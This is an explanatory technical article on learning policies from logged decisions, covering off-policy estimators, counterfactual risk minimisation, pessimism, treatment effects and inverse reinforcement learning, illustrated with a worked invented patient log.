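# Learning from Logged Decisions: Optimal Policies, Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning

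## What a decision log contains and what can be estimated from it

A decision log is a fixed record of past decisions. Each entry describes a situation an agent faced and the action the agent took, and many logs also record the outcome. Hospitals create these records when they treat patients, search engines and advertising systems when they serve pages, and transplant centres when they accept or turn down donor organs. Learning from logged decisions is the branch of machine learning and statistics that works with these records when nobody can go back and try a different action.

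People use decision logs for different purposes. One hospital may want a better rule for treating the next patient. Another may want to know what rule its doctors have been following, what they seem to be aiming at, or whether their view of a treatment shifted over the years. Each purpose requires estimating a different quantity, and a method that estimates one correctly can be badly wrong about another. These quantities are easy to confuse because the methods often use the same columns of the same table.

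### The log and its vocabulary

In the simplest case, a log is a list of triples (X, A, Y). The context X is what the agent knew about the case when choosing, A is the action, and Y is the outcome, a number that by convention is larger when things go better. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) uses this format for trauma care and in-vitro fertilisation. The action can also come from a very large set of possibilities. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) studies logs in which the action is a piece of text, such as a reply to someone seeking help on a mental health forum. In that example, the context is the person's post and the conversation so far, and the outcome measures empathy or engagement.

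An invented log illustrates the definitions. Doctors saw 1,000 patients with the same disease, noted whether each case was mild or severe, treated some of the patients, and recorded who recovered.

| Severity | Action | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Treated | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Mild | Untreated | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Severe | Treated | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Severe | Untreated | 100 | 20 | 20% |

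Suppose severity was the only thing that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patient's recovery, and that the rates have no sampling error.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context, written π(a | x). The observed policy (also called the behaviour, logging or demonstrator policy) is the one that produced the log, and here it treats 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. The propensity of an entry is the probability with which the observed policy chose the logged action in that context, for example 0.20 for a treated mild patient and 0.80 for an untreated one. Some logs store the propensity. *Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014), on software that learns while it acts, defines a record as the context, action, reward and propensity. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) also takes propensities as known, since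 an engineer who designs a randomised system sets them. Doctors do not record these probabilities, so an analyst of a medical log has to estimate them. The analyst uses propensities to reweight outcomes recorded under one policy into an estimate for another.

Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. Only one can be observed, so a doctor who treats a patient never sees Y(0). Machine-learning researchers call this kind of record bandit feedback, after the gambler who sees the payout only of the slot machine just played. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, contrast it with supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer. A log from a search engine or an ad server is biased, because it mostly contains the choices the old system favoured, and incomplete, because it holds no feedback on the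 alternatives the system passed over.

The treatment effect in a context is the change in expected outcome from treating there, τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]. In the patient log, it is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 for mild cases and 0.50 − 0.20 = +0.30 for severe ones, so the treatment harms the mildly ill and helps the severely ill. Treating everybody would give 55% recovery and treating nobody 45%, so the treatment is beneficial on average. Comparing recovery rates without accounting for severity gives the wrong sign, since 260 of the 500 treated patients recovered (52%) against 300 of the 500 untreated (60%). This happens because the doctors mostly treated patients who were already likely to do badly.

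*Inverse Online Learning* (Chan, Curth and van der Schaar, 2022) distinguishes a treatment's true effect from its perceived effect, which is the effect the doctor believed it had when choosing it. If the doctor's model of the disease is too simple, the two may never match, even after long experience.

The value of a policy is its expected outcome, V(π) = E[Y(A)] with A drawn from π, which is the average outcome if the policy were followed. Half of the patients have mild cases and half severe, so the observed policy has value 0.56, the recovery rate in the log (560 of 1,000). The optimal policy is the one with the highest value in the real environment. For a choice between two actions, *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) gives the rule of treating exactly where the treatment effect is not negative. Here that means treating only the severe cases, with value 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.60.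 The gap of 0.04 is the regret of the observed policy. One quarter of it comes from the mild patients whom the doctors treated, and three quarters from the 100 severe patients whom they did not treat.

There can be more than one optimal policy. If a treatment makes no difference in some context, treating and not treating are both optimal there, and algorithms trained on the same data may give conflicting recommendations. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues therefore propose that a method should sometimes return a set of treatments and leave the choice to the clinician.

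### Conditions for reading effects off a log

All of these effects and values depend on assumptions. One is consistency, which means that the recorded outcome equals the potential outcome of the action taken. Another is unconfoundedness, or ignorability, which means that among patients with the same context, the choice of action carries no further information about the potential outcomes. The invented log satisfies unconfoundedness by construction, but a real log may not.

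Overlap means that, in each relevant context, the log contains every action one wants to assess. Authors differ in how much overlap they require. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues require every treatment to have positive probability for every kind of patient. Schweisthal and colleagues require only that the observed policy sometimes takes the actions the new policy would take. *Policy Learning with Abstention* uses a stricter version, in which the probability of treatment lies between some κ and 1 − κ in all contexts. The patient log meets this condition with κ = 0.20.

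The difference between these versions matters in practice. If the doctors had treated all 500 severe patients, we could still estimate the value of treating only severe cases, because the log would have plenty of treated severe patients and untreated mild ones. But we could not estimate the effect of treatment on severe patients, so we could not tell whether any other policy does better. More data from the same doctors would not help. Swaminathan and Joachims point out more generally that when a logging policy never tries some actions, learning can in some cases stay suboptimal however large the log grows.

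The joint distribution of a log splits into three factors, which *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) writes out for medical data. P(X) is how often each kind of case arrives, P(A | X) is the observed policy, or how often doctors choose each action in a given case, and P(Y | X, A) is how likely each outcome is after that action. The families of methods differ largely in which factors they use. Imitation estimates P(A | X) and can ignore the rest. A treatment effect compares P(Y | X, A) across actions. The value of a new policy combines P(X) and P(Y | X, A), with the new policy replacing P(A | X).

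### One decision or a chain of decisions

Each of the 1,000 patients came once, and treating one did not affect who came next, which makes this a contextual bandit problem. If the same patients came back every month, today's choice would affect how ill each of them was at the next visit, and the problem would be a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In the MDP literature, the context is called the state. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, treats the contextual bandit as an MDP with a horizon of one. In its causal diagrams, only the MDP has an arrow from the action to the next state. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes the same distinction and adds that the learner's work is mostly estimation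 under uncertainty unless states evolve, in which case the learner must also plan.

Whether to treat a real problem as a bandit or as a sequential problem is partly a modelling choice. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) models the allocation of donor livers as a bandit, on the ground that the supply of newly arriving organs hardly depends on earlier allocations. That is reasonable for the organs but less so for the patients, who stay on the waiting list after an offer falls through. Chan and colleagues, who also use the one-step model for livers, cite a finding that 84% of the patients who died while waiting had at least a moderately high score for liver disease and had already declined an offer.

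With many steps, the value of a policy becomes an expected sum of outcomes over time, usually with a discount factor γ below one that gives later outcomes less weight. The context may also need to include earlier steps. *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Hüyük and colleagues, 2020) lets the policy depend on the patient's whole history of measurements and treatments, because doctors respond to how a condition has developed as well as to the latest reading.

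When decisions form a chain, a log must also record the state that follows each action if one wants to infer the reward behind the behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from triples of state, action and next state, with no outcomes. It needs the next states because an agent who looks ahead chooses an action both for its immediate reward and for the states it leads to. Suppose a drug brings no relief this month but keeps a patient's illness mild next month. Doctors who prescribe it often may value something about the drug itself, or they may value the easier month that follows. Contexts and actions alone are consistent with both explanations. The next states show where the drug leads, so the analyst can work out how much of its appeal comes from its later effects.

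To get this information, older methods of inverse reinforcement learning assumed that the analyst knows the dynamics of the environment or can experiment in it, as Bica and colleagues note. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) sorts the field by that kind of access and defines "offline" methods as those that have only the behaviour data. In text generation, nobody needs to record the next state separately, because the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the two joined together.

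### Seven problems and their answers

Chan and colleagues list seven problems that researchers study with this kind of data, each with its input and target. The table is based on their list, and its last column gives the answers for the patient log.

| Problem | Input | Target | Answer in the patient log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning of optimal policies | Contexts, actions and outcomes, in order | The best policy so far, at each time | Should settle on treating only severe cases |
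| Learning from logged bandits | Contexts, actions, outcomes | The optimal policy | Treat only severe cases (value 0.60, against 0.56 observed) |
| Treatment-effect estimation | Contexts, actions, outcomes | The true effect in each context | −0.10 mild, +0.30 severe |
| Imitation learning | Contexts, actions | The observed policy | Treat 20% of mild, 80% of severe |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Contexts, actions | The reward the agent appears to pursue | Reward of treating: −1.39 mild, +1.39 severe |
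| Counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning | Contexts, actions, outcomes | The same, built from potential outcomes | Reward of treating: −0.10 mild, +0.30 severe, if recovery has weight 1 |
| Inverse online learning | Contexts, actions and outcomes, in order | The observed policy at each time | 20% and 80% throughout, if the doctors never changed |

Chan, Curth and van der Schaar give the inputs for one-step decisions. In a multi-step problem, both kinds of reward inference also need next states or some substitute for them.

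Online learning differs from the other six because the learner chooses the actions. It sees patients one at a time, decides whether to treat each one, observes the result and revises its policy, so it can run on a finished log only in simulation. It also loses reward when it chooses badly. Agarwal and colleagues measure this loss by cumulative regret, the total reward by which the learner falls short of the optimal policy over all rounds. Learning from logged bandits also aims to find the optimal policy and loses no reward while learning, but it can use only the results of the actions the doctors chose.

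The optimal policy depends only on the sign of each effect, so a method can find the policy without estimating the effects accurately. For example, it could report effects of −0.01 and +0.90, both far from the true values, and still recommend the right treatment for everyone.

The rewards of −1.39 and +1.39 come from the doctors' choices alone. In the usual model, a softmax policy, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so actions with higher reward are more likely. The reward of treating relative to not treating is then the logarithm of the odds of treatment: ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39 for mild cases and ln(0.80/0.20) = +1.39 for severe ones. Not treating has reward zero by convention, and some such convention is needed because adding the same amount to the reward of both actions leaves the behaviour unchanged. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning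 with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* traces the zero-reward reference action to economic models of choice, where it is often the option of doing nothing. Once the analyst fixes the convention, the dynamics and the discount factor, the logarithm of the policy determines the reward uniquely, according to a lemma in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The two inferred rewards have the same signs as the treatment effects in this example, but they don't measure those effects. A treatment effect is a difference in recovery rates, while an inferred reward is on a log-odds scale. The two rewards are equal in size, although the treatment helps severe patients three times as much as it harms mild ones. More important, the rewards don't depend on whether patients recovered. If only 10% of treated severe patients had recovered, the effect in severe cases would fall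 from +0.30 to −0.10, and the optimal policy would be to treat no one. The inferred reward would still be +1.39, because the doctors' choices in the log would be the same.

Counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning does use the outcomes. Bica and colleagues define the reward of an action as a weighted sum of its expected potential outcomes and estimate the weights from behaviour. In their cancer example, the outcomes are tumour volume and side effects. A doctor who wants both to be small has two negative weights, and a weight larger in magnitude on tumour volume than on side effects indicates more aggressive treatment. The patient log has only one outcome, so there is a single weight, and at weight 1 the reward of treating equals the treatment effect by construction. As Chan and colleagues object, the method assumes that the doctors perceived the true effects.

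Inverse online learning does not assume that the policy stays constant, so it needs the order of the entries, which a table of counts omits. If the doctors had treated 90 of the first 250 mild patients and 10 of the last 250, their overall rate would still be 20%, and the table would not show that their policy had changed.

### Prescriptive and descriptive aims

Chan and colleagues class three of the seven problems (online learning, learning from logged bandits and effect estimation) as forward-looking, because they concern how somebody should act. The other four look back and summarise how somebody did act. Imitation can serve either purpose. An engineer who copies an expert driver to build a good driver uses the copy as a guide to how to drive, and implicitly assumes that the expert drives well. An auditor who copies a hospital's policy to inspect it doesn't need to assume that the policy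 is good. Hüyük and colleagues make the same distinction for rewards, between what an agent ought to be optimising and what it appears to be optimising.

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) generalise the distinction in *Inverse Decision Modeling*. They start from three kinds of decision analysis. Normative analysis defines ideal behaviour, prescriptive analysis looks for ways to move actual behaviour closer to the ideal, and descriptive analysis characterises actual behaviour. They argue that description has to come first, since nobody can correct a practice without knowing what is wrong with it.

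The framework has two mappings. A planner takes a problem setting and some parameters (a reward function, a discount factor, a bias in the agent's beliefs) and produces behaviour, meaning a probability distribution over sequences of observations and actions. An inverse planner maps behaviour back to parameters, but it cannot recover all of them. Without assumptions about how the agent plans, the analyst can infer nothing useful about the parameters from behaviour alone, because any reward is consistent with any behaviour under a suitable planner. The analyst therefore splits the parameters into a normative part, which the analyst fixes, and a descriptive part, which is estimated from the data. Running the inverse planner and then the planner projects the real behaviour onto a simpler space, giving the closest behaviour that the chosen parameters can express. Standard inverse reinforcement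 learning is the special case in which the descriptive part is the reward and everything else is fixed, typically by assuming that the agent knows the environment and optimises perfectly or nearly so.

An investigator may also decide what the reward ought to be, fix it, and then estimate how consistently the agent pursues it or how optimistic the agent's beliefs seem. In the patient log, for example, we can fix the true effects at −0.10 and +0.30 and suppose that the doctors treat with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−α(τ − β))), a rule of the kind that Chan, Curth and van der Schaar use. The parameter α measures how sharply choices respond to the effect τ, and β is the effect at which a doctor is indifferent. The observed shares of 20% and 80% then give α = 6.93 and β = 0.10. Under this model, the doctors behave as if a treatment had to raise the chance of recovery by ten percentage points to be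 worth giving, perhaps because of its cost or side effects.

Jarrett and colleagues claim only that clinicians behave as if they had these parameters, not that the parameters describe what clinicians think. The interpretation depends on the structure the analyst chose. If α stays at 6.93 but the threshold β is set to zero and the perceived effects can differ from the true ones, the same shares imply that the doctors believed the effects were −0.20 and +0.20. They would then have overestimated the harm to mild patients and underestimated the benefit to severe ones, with no hidden cost involved. Both accounts reproduce the log exactly, so a reason to prefer one has to come from outside the log, such as asking the doctors what they expected the treatment to do.

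## The case for estimating the best policy from recorded outcomes

Researchers who want the best policy use a log as evidence of what each action does in each context. The agent who chose the actions matters only because its choices determined which outcomes the log contains. If the propensities are on record, an analyst can correct for this selection without knowing what the agent wanted or believed. A log from a mediocre policy that varied its choices can be more useful than one from an excellent policy that never did.

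### Learning while acting

The problem is simplest when the learner still controls the actions. In each round of a contextual bandit, the learner draws one of K actions from a probability distribution that depends on the context. Researchers measure its regret over T rounds against the best policy in some class Π.

A learner that always picks the action with the best record so far can get stuck on a worse one. If the first three severe patients it treats fail to recover, which happens one time in eight at a recovery rate of 50%, it may stop treating severe patients and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. So the learner has to explore by sometimes taking actions that look inferior. The crudest method, ε-greedy, picks an action at random in a fixed share of rounds. Agarwal and colleagues note that the regret of such methods over T rounds grows as T^(2/3), while the best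 known guarantees grow as √T. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would give a regret of 10,000 at the first rate and 1,000 at the second.

The older algorithms with √T regret kept a separate weight for every policy in Π, which is impossible when the class is large. Agarwal and colleagues instead assume access to an oracle, a routine that takes a list of contexts with a reward for every action and returns the policy with the highest total reward. Any classification algorithm that can treat some errors as worse than others can serve as the oracle. Their algorithm, ILOVETOCONBANDITS, works as follows.

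1. It fills in the missing outcomes. The chosen action gets its outcome divided by the probability of choosing it, and every other action gets zero.
2. It looks for a probability distribution over policies that meets two constraints. The average estimated regret must be small, and every policy's actions must be likely enough to keep the variance of that policy's estimated value under a limit. The limit is tight for policies that look good and loose for policies that look bad.
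3. It builds this distribution piece by piece. The oracle finds a policy that breaks the variance limit, the algorithm gives that policy more weight, and the loop ends when no policy breaks the limit.
4. It draws a policy from the distribution for each new case, keeps a small minimum probability on every action, and recomputes the distribution only at scheduled times.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T rounds is of order √(KT ln(T|Π|/δ)) + K ln(T|Π|/δ). The algorithm makes on the order of √(KT / ln(|Π|/δ)) oracle calls in total, up to logarithmic factors. With ten actions, a million rounds and ln(|Π|/δ) = 20, that expression is about 700, far less than one call per round. The previous algorithm of this kind with optimal regret needed on the order of T⁵ calls.

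Agarwal and colleagues tested a streaming variant on 781,265 news documents. The learner guessed each document's category and received feedback only on whether the guess was right. The variant misclassified 5.3% of documents, compared with 14.8% for ε-greedy and 5.1% for a classifier given every correct label. It did best with a single policy and a small, shrinking amount of random exploration, which somewhat surprised them. The elaborate distribution over policies matters for the worst-case guarantee, but this dataset was easier than the worst case.

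Later algorithms mostly replaced the classifier with a regression that predicts the outcome from the context and action. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) gives a general version for large action sets. At the start of each epoch, the algorithm fits the regression to the previous epoch's data. For each new context, it then balances actions with high predicted outcomes against actions that would make the predictions more reliable. It needs only about log T regressions, or log log T when T is known in advance. But Qin and Zhang's main analysis assumes that the true outcome function belongs to the class they fit, an assumption that Agarwal and colleagues do not need.

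### What changes when the log is fixed

Once the log is finished, the learner can't explore. But it can compare many candidate policies on the same records, as Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) point out in *Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization*.

A further difficulty arises if a learning algorithm made the log, because each action then depends on earlier outcomes and the entries are not independent. Suppose a treatment cures half of all patients, and a learner treats a second patient only if the first recovers. Half the time, the first patient does not recover and the log shows a recovery rate of zero. Otherwise, the log shows one recovery and a second patient with even odds, for an average rate of 75%. The expected recovery rate in the log is therefore 37.5%, below the true rate of 50%, because the learner collects more data after a recovery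 but stops after a failure.

### Propensity weighting

Propensity weighting, also called inverse propensity scoring or importance sampling, corrects for the observed policy's choices. Let π₀ be the observed policy, π the policy to assess, and pᵢ = π₀(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) the propensity of entry i. The estimate is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ Yᵢ, where wᵢ = π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / pᵢ.

An action that the observed policy took half as often as the new policy would take it counts double. To see that the estimate is unbiased, take the expectation of one term in a given context x. The observed policy picks action a with probability π₀(a | x), so

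E[wY | X = x] = Σₐ π₀(a | x) · [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] · E[Y | X = x, A = a] = Σₐ π(a | x) E[Y(a) | X = x].

The π₀ terms cancel, and averaging over contexts gives V(π). The cancellation needs overlap, since π₀ must be positive wherever π is. The last step needs consistency and unconfoundedness, because it replaces the outcomes of people who received an action with the outcomes everyone would have had under that action.

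In the patient log, the policy of treating only severe cases agrees with the doctors' choices for 400 untreated mild patients and 400 treated severe patients. Of these, 280 mild patients and 200 severe patients recovered. Both groups have propensity 0.8, so the estimate is (280/0.8 + 200/0.8)/1000 = 0.60, which is the true value.

The proof also covers a log made by a learning algorithm, provided that pᵢ is the action's probability at the moment of choice, given everything that had happened so far, and that this probability is never zero for an action the new policy might take. Each term then has the right expectation whatever came before it. The usual calculation of how far an average of independent terms can stray from its expectation no longer works, because the terms may depend on one another. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2026) replaces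 it with an inequality for supermartingales, which are sequences that do not rise on average given their past. The resulting error bound has the same form as the one for independent records and holds for every update of the policy simultaneously.

Many organisations have logs from several policies, and pooling them can make an estimate less precise. For example, a second hospital with 1,000 similar patients might treat 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones. For the policy of treating only severe cases, the first hospital's log gives a standard error of 0.020. Pooling both logs raises it to 0.028, because the few useful records from the second hospital carry a weight of 5. *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2019) studies an estimator that weights each log in inverse proportion to its variance. In this example, it would lower the standard error to 0.018.

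### Clipping, self-normalisation and outcome models

The main weakness of propensity weighting is its high variance. If a policy always chooses the same action in a given context, every matching record has weight 1/p, so rare actions produce a few very large terms. The table compares the main remedies on two policies, with standard errors in brackets for a log of 1,000 patients.

| Estimator | Treat only severe (true value 0.60) | Treat only mild (true value 0.40) |
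|---|---|---|
| Propensity weighting | 0.60 (0.020) | 0.40 (0.043) |
| Clipped, weights at most 2 | 0.60 (0.020) | 0.16 (0.017) |
| Self-normalised | 0.60 (0.017) | 0.40 (0.035) |
| Direct method, severity ignored | 0.56 (0.016) | 0.56 (0.016) |
| Doubly robust, severity ignored | 0.60 (0.017) | 0.40 (0.037) |
| Doubly robust, correct outcome model | 0.60 (0.017) | 0.40 (0.032) |

Clipping replaces each weight w by min(w, M) for some cap M. This limits the variance, but when outcomes are never negative it biases the estimate downward, most of all for policies unlike the observed one. More data does not remove this bias. Aouali and Sakhi (2025), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, work out which policy each estimator would select from unlimited data, and find that clipping can select an inferior policy that favours common actions. Suppose the doctors had treated only 5% of severe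 patients and the analyst capped weights at 5. Treating severe patients would then score 0.05 × 5 × 0.50 = 0.125 and not treating them 0.20, so the analyst would reject a treatment that raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points.

Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, giving Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Suppose every patient in the log had recovered, so every policy has value 1. If 840 records, instead of the expected 800, happened to match the new policy, plain weighting would give 1.05, while the self-normalised estimate would still be 1. The ratio is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the log grows.

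The direct method fits a model r̂(x, a) of the expected outcome and averages the model's predictions over the actions the new policy would take, without using propensities. Its variance is low, but its bias can be severe because the model has to extrapolate to actions that are rare in the log. A model that ignores severity predicts 52% recovery with treatment and 60% without, so it assigns the same value to both policies in the table and the highest value to treating nobody.

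Doubly robust estimation starts from the direct method and uses propensity weighting to correct the model's errors:

V̂_DR(π) = (1/n) Σ { Σₐ π(a | Xᵢ) r̂(Xᵢ, a) + wᵢ (Yᵢ − r̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) }.

With the severity-blind model, the direct estimate for treating only severe cases is 0.56. The model predicts 240 recoveries among the 400 untreated mild patients, but 280 recovered. It predicts 208 among the 400 treated severe patients, but 200 recovered. The correction is (40/0.8 − 8/0.8)/1000 = 0.04, which raises the estimate to 0.60.

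The method is called doubly robust because only the propensities or the outcome model needs to be right. For a policy that makes a definite choice, the bias is the average over contexts of (1 − p/p̂)(r̂ − r), where p and r are the true propensity and expected outcome of the chosen action and p̂ and r̂ are the values the analyst used. The bias is zero if either factor is zero. If an analyst wrongly took all propensities to be 0.5, plain weighting would estimate the value of treating only severe cases as 0.96. Doubly robust estimation would still give 0.60 with the correct outcome model, and 0.62 with the severity-blind model. A good model also reduces the variance, since the weights multiply only the residuals. The remaining variance can still be large when p is small, so practitioners often clip the weights here too.

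### Counterfactual risk minimisation

Assessing one policy is easier than choosing among thousands. The table shows that the standard error for treating only mild cases is twice that for treating only severe ones, and in a large class some policies will have far larger errors. Picking the highest estimate then tends to select a policy that the log barely covers and that scored well by luck. Swaminathan and Joachims addressed this in 2015 with a principle they called counterfactual risk minimisation. It selects the policy that maximises

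V̂_M(π) − λ √(Var̂(π)/n),

where V̂_M is the clipped estimate, Var̂ is the sample variance of its terms, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty comes from a bound they proved for outcomes between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − γ, every policy in the class satisfies

V(π) ≥ V̂_M(π) − √(18 Var̂(π) Q/n) − 15MQ/(n − 1),

where Q grows with the logarithm of the richness of the class and with the confidence required. The objective therefore maximises a guaranteed value.

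The scale of the outcomes matters. If an analyst coded recovery as 0 and failure to recover as −1, a policy that gave everyone a third drug, which no doctor had ever used, would match no records and score 0, the best possible value. Coding the worst outcome as 0 instead treats an untried action as the worst case.

Their algorithm POEM (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models) applies this objective to softmax policies with linear scores. The square root in the penalty involves the whole dataset, which rules out ordinary stochastic gradient descent. POEM replaces the square root with an upper bound that is a sum over records, takes gradient steps on that bound, and computes a new bound after each pass through the data.

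In their experiments, Swaminathan and Joachims converted four labelled datasets into logs. They trained a weak classifier on 5% of the labels, let it sample sets of labels for each item, and recorded only how many labels were wrong. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test item, with both off-policy methods trained by stochastic gradients.

| Dataset | Logging policy | Propensity weighting, no penalty | POEM | Classifier given all labels |
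|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.543 | 1.519 | 1.143 | 0.659 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.614 | 4.517 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 3.023 | 2.522 | 1.189 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 1.118 | 0.996 | 0.222 |

POEM outperformed the logging policy on every dataset but fell well short of a classifier with full information. Some of its advantage over unpenalised weighting probably came from easier optimisation. With an optimiser that processes the whole dataset at once, the two methods' scores were closer, at 1.193 and 1.168 on Scene and 0.921 and 0.918 on LYRL. When the researchers made the logging policy progressively less random, POEM's improvement faded until POEM only matched the policy's own most probable choices.

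### Pessimism

Counterfactual risk minimisation is an early example of pessimism, the strategy of choosing the policy with the best lower confidence bound. Suppose one policy has an estimated value of 0.60 with standard error 0.020, and another has 0.63 with standard error 0.043. If the lower bound is two standard errors below the estimate, the bounds are 0.560 and 0.544, so a pessimist picks the first policy.

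The justification takes one line. Let L(π) be a lower bound that holds for all policies at once, π̂ the policy with the highest L, and π* the optimal policy. Then

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π*).

The first step holds because L(π̂) is at most V(π̂), and the second because π̂ maximises L. So the regret is at most the gap between the optimal policy's value and the lower bound on that value. Poor coverage of other policies in the log doesn't weaken this guarantee, since their low bounds only make them less likely to be chosen. By contrast, the guarantees for methods that maximise the point estimate require overlap for every policy in the class. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, credit Ying Jin and colleagues with showing that overlap for the optimal policy is enough when the propensities are known.

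Wan, Li and Wu extend the result to goals other than the average outcome. A hospital, for example, might want to maximise the average outcome among the worst-off tenth of its patients. Their method estimates the whole distribution of outcomes under each policy. If a policy would take an action that the log never contains, the method assumes the worst possible outcome. The regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as for the average outcome, and they prove that no faster rate is possible.

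Much recent work looks for estimators that already include the right amount of pessimism. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, derived a family of bounds and asked which estimator makes them tightest. One member of the family led back to a form of clipping. The tightest led to a new estimator,

V̂_λ(π) = (1/n) Σ (1/λ) ln(1 + λwᵢYᵢ),

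which leaves small terms almost unchanged and compresses large ones. At λ = 0.1, a term of 1.25 becomes 1.18, a term of 5 becomes 4.05 and a term of 100 becomes 24. In the patient log, this reduces the estimate for treating only severe cases from 0.60 to 0.57, and the estimate for treating only mild cases from 0.40 to 0.32. Its bias is at most λS and its variance at most S/n, where S measures the mismatch between the new policy and the observed one.

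The error bound is tighter for overestimates than for underestimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate exceeds the true value by at most ln(2/δ)/(λn) and falls short of it by at most λS + ln(2/δ)/(λn). The limit on overestimation does not involve S, so it is the same for every policy, however much that policy differs from the observed one. With 1,000 records, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.037. An analyst with a short list of candidates can therefore pick the one with the highest smoothed estimate, without a separate penalty.

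For an infinite class of policies, Sakhi and colleagues use PAC-Bayes theory. The learner outputs a probability distribution over policies, with a penalty for moving it away from a reference distribution fixed in advance. The two-sided bound limits how much the chosen policy can be overrated and how much the optimal policy can be underrated. This keeps the regret to the order of 1/√n when λ is set to 1/√n and the log covers the optimal actions. Haddouche and Sakhi note that the rate is no faster when the observed policy is already optimal, because S does not vanish. They adjust the estimator to speed up convergence, and in their experiments retraining on a growing log beat training once on a fixed one.

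Heavy-tailed outcomes, such as revenue, create a different problem, because a few huge values can dominate any average. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with (1/λ) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(λwᵢYᵢ)] for a negative λ, so that a very large weighted outcome wᵢYᵢ adds almost nothing to the sum. In a toy test with 1,000 draws from a heavy-tailed distribution whose mean was 1, the ordinary average had a mean squared error of 1.02 and the new estimator 0.06. However, the new estimator had a bias of 0.16, which remained with 10,000 draws because λ stayed fixed. Its regret bound shrinks more slowly for heavier tails and reaches the usual 1/√n rate when the weighted outcomes have finite variance.

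Pessimism can also guide a learner that is still acting, although exploration is usually associated with optimism. In *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025) update the policy every round with a clipped estimate and a variance penalty. They subtract 1 from each weight, so the method estimates how much a candidate differs from the policies already in use, and the estimate has little variance when the candidate is close to them. Under the most favourable version of their assumptions, regret grows only as the square of log T. The key assumption is that any policy with nearly optimal value chooses actions with nearly the same probabilities as the optimal policy.

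### Very large action sets

When a shop or streaming service has a million items to recommend, most items have tiny propensities or never appear in the log. Analysts can group the items and weight by the probability of the group, which reduces variance but cannot distinguish items within a group. Adding an outcome model restores some of that detail. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) also develops a direct method in which actions share hidden factors, so that data on one item inform predictions about similar ones.

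Aouali and Sakhi argue that most of this effort goes into the wrong problem. A better estimate of value helps only if an optimiser can find the policy that maximises it. They show that with softmax policies, gradient ascent on propensity-weighted objectives can stall for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions, and that the number of poor local maxima can grow exponentially. Grouping items does not help if the policy still assigns a separate probability to each one. Restricting the policy to items in the log, or learning only which group to pick, makes the search easier.

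Their preferred objective is a weighted log-likelihood, (1/n) Σ g(Yᵢ, pᵢ) ln π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ), where g is a positive weight that can depend on the outcome and the propensity. This is behaviour cloning with greater weight on the actions that turned out well. For linear softmax policies it is concave, so it has no poor local maxima. They compared the two kinds of objective on datasets with 60,000, 200,000 and a million actions. An objective's ease of optimisation predicted the quality of the learned policy better than its accuracy in estimating value did.

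However, the objective does not estimate a policy's value, and the policy that maximises it may not be optimal. With g = Y/p and unlimited data, this policy picks each action with probability proportional to that action's expected outcome. In the patient log, it would treat 46% of mild cases and 71% of severe ones, and its value would be 0.53, worse than the doctors' 0.56. Always taking this policy's most probable action would be optimal here. An analyst who uses this kind of objective still needs a separate estimator to check the resulting policy's value.

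### Treatment effects and treatment rules

Medical statisticians and economists often approach the same goal through treatment effects. For a choice between treating and not treating, the value of a policy is

V(π) = E[Y(0)] + E[π(1 | X) τ(X)].

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy maximizes the second. It treats where τ(x) is positive and doesn't where τ(x) is negative. In the patient log, the value is 0.45 − 0.05m + 0.15s, where m and s are the shares of mild and severe patients treated, so the best choice is m = 0 and s = 1. If treatment has a cost c in the same units as the outcome, the best policy treats where τ(x) exceeds c.

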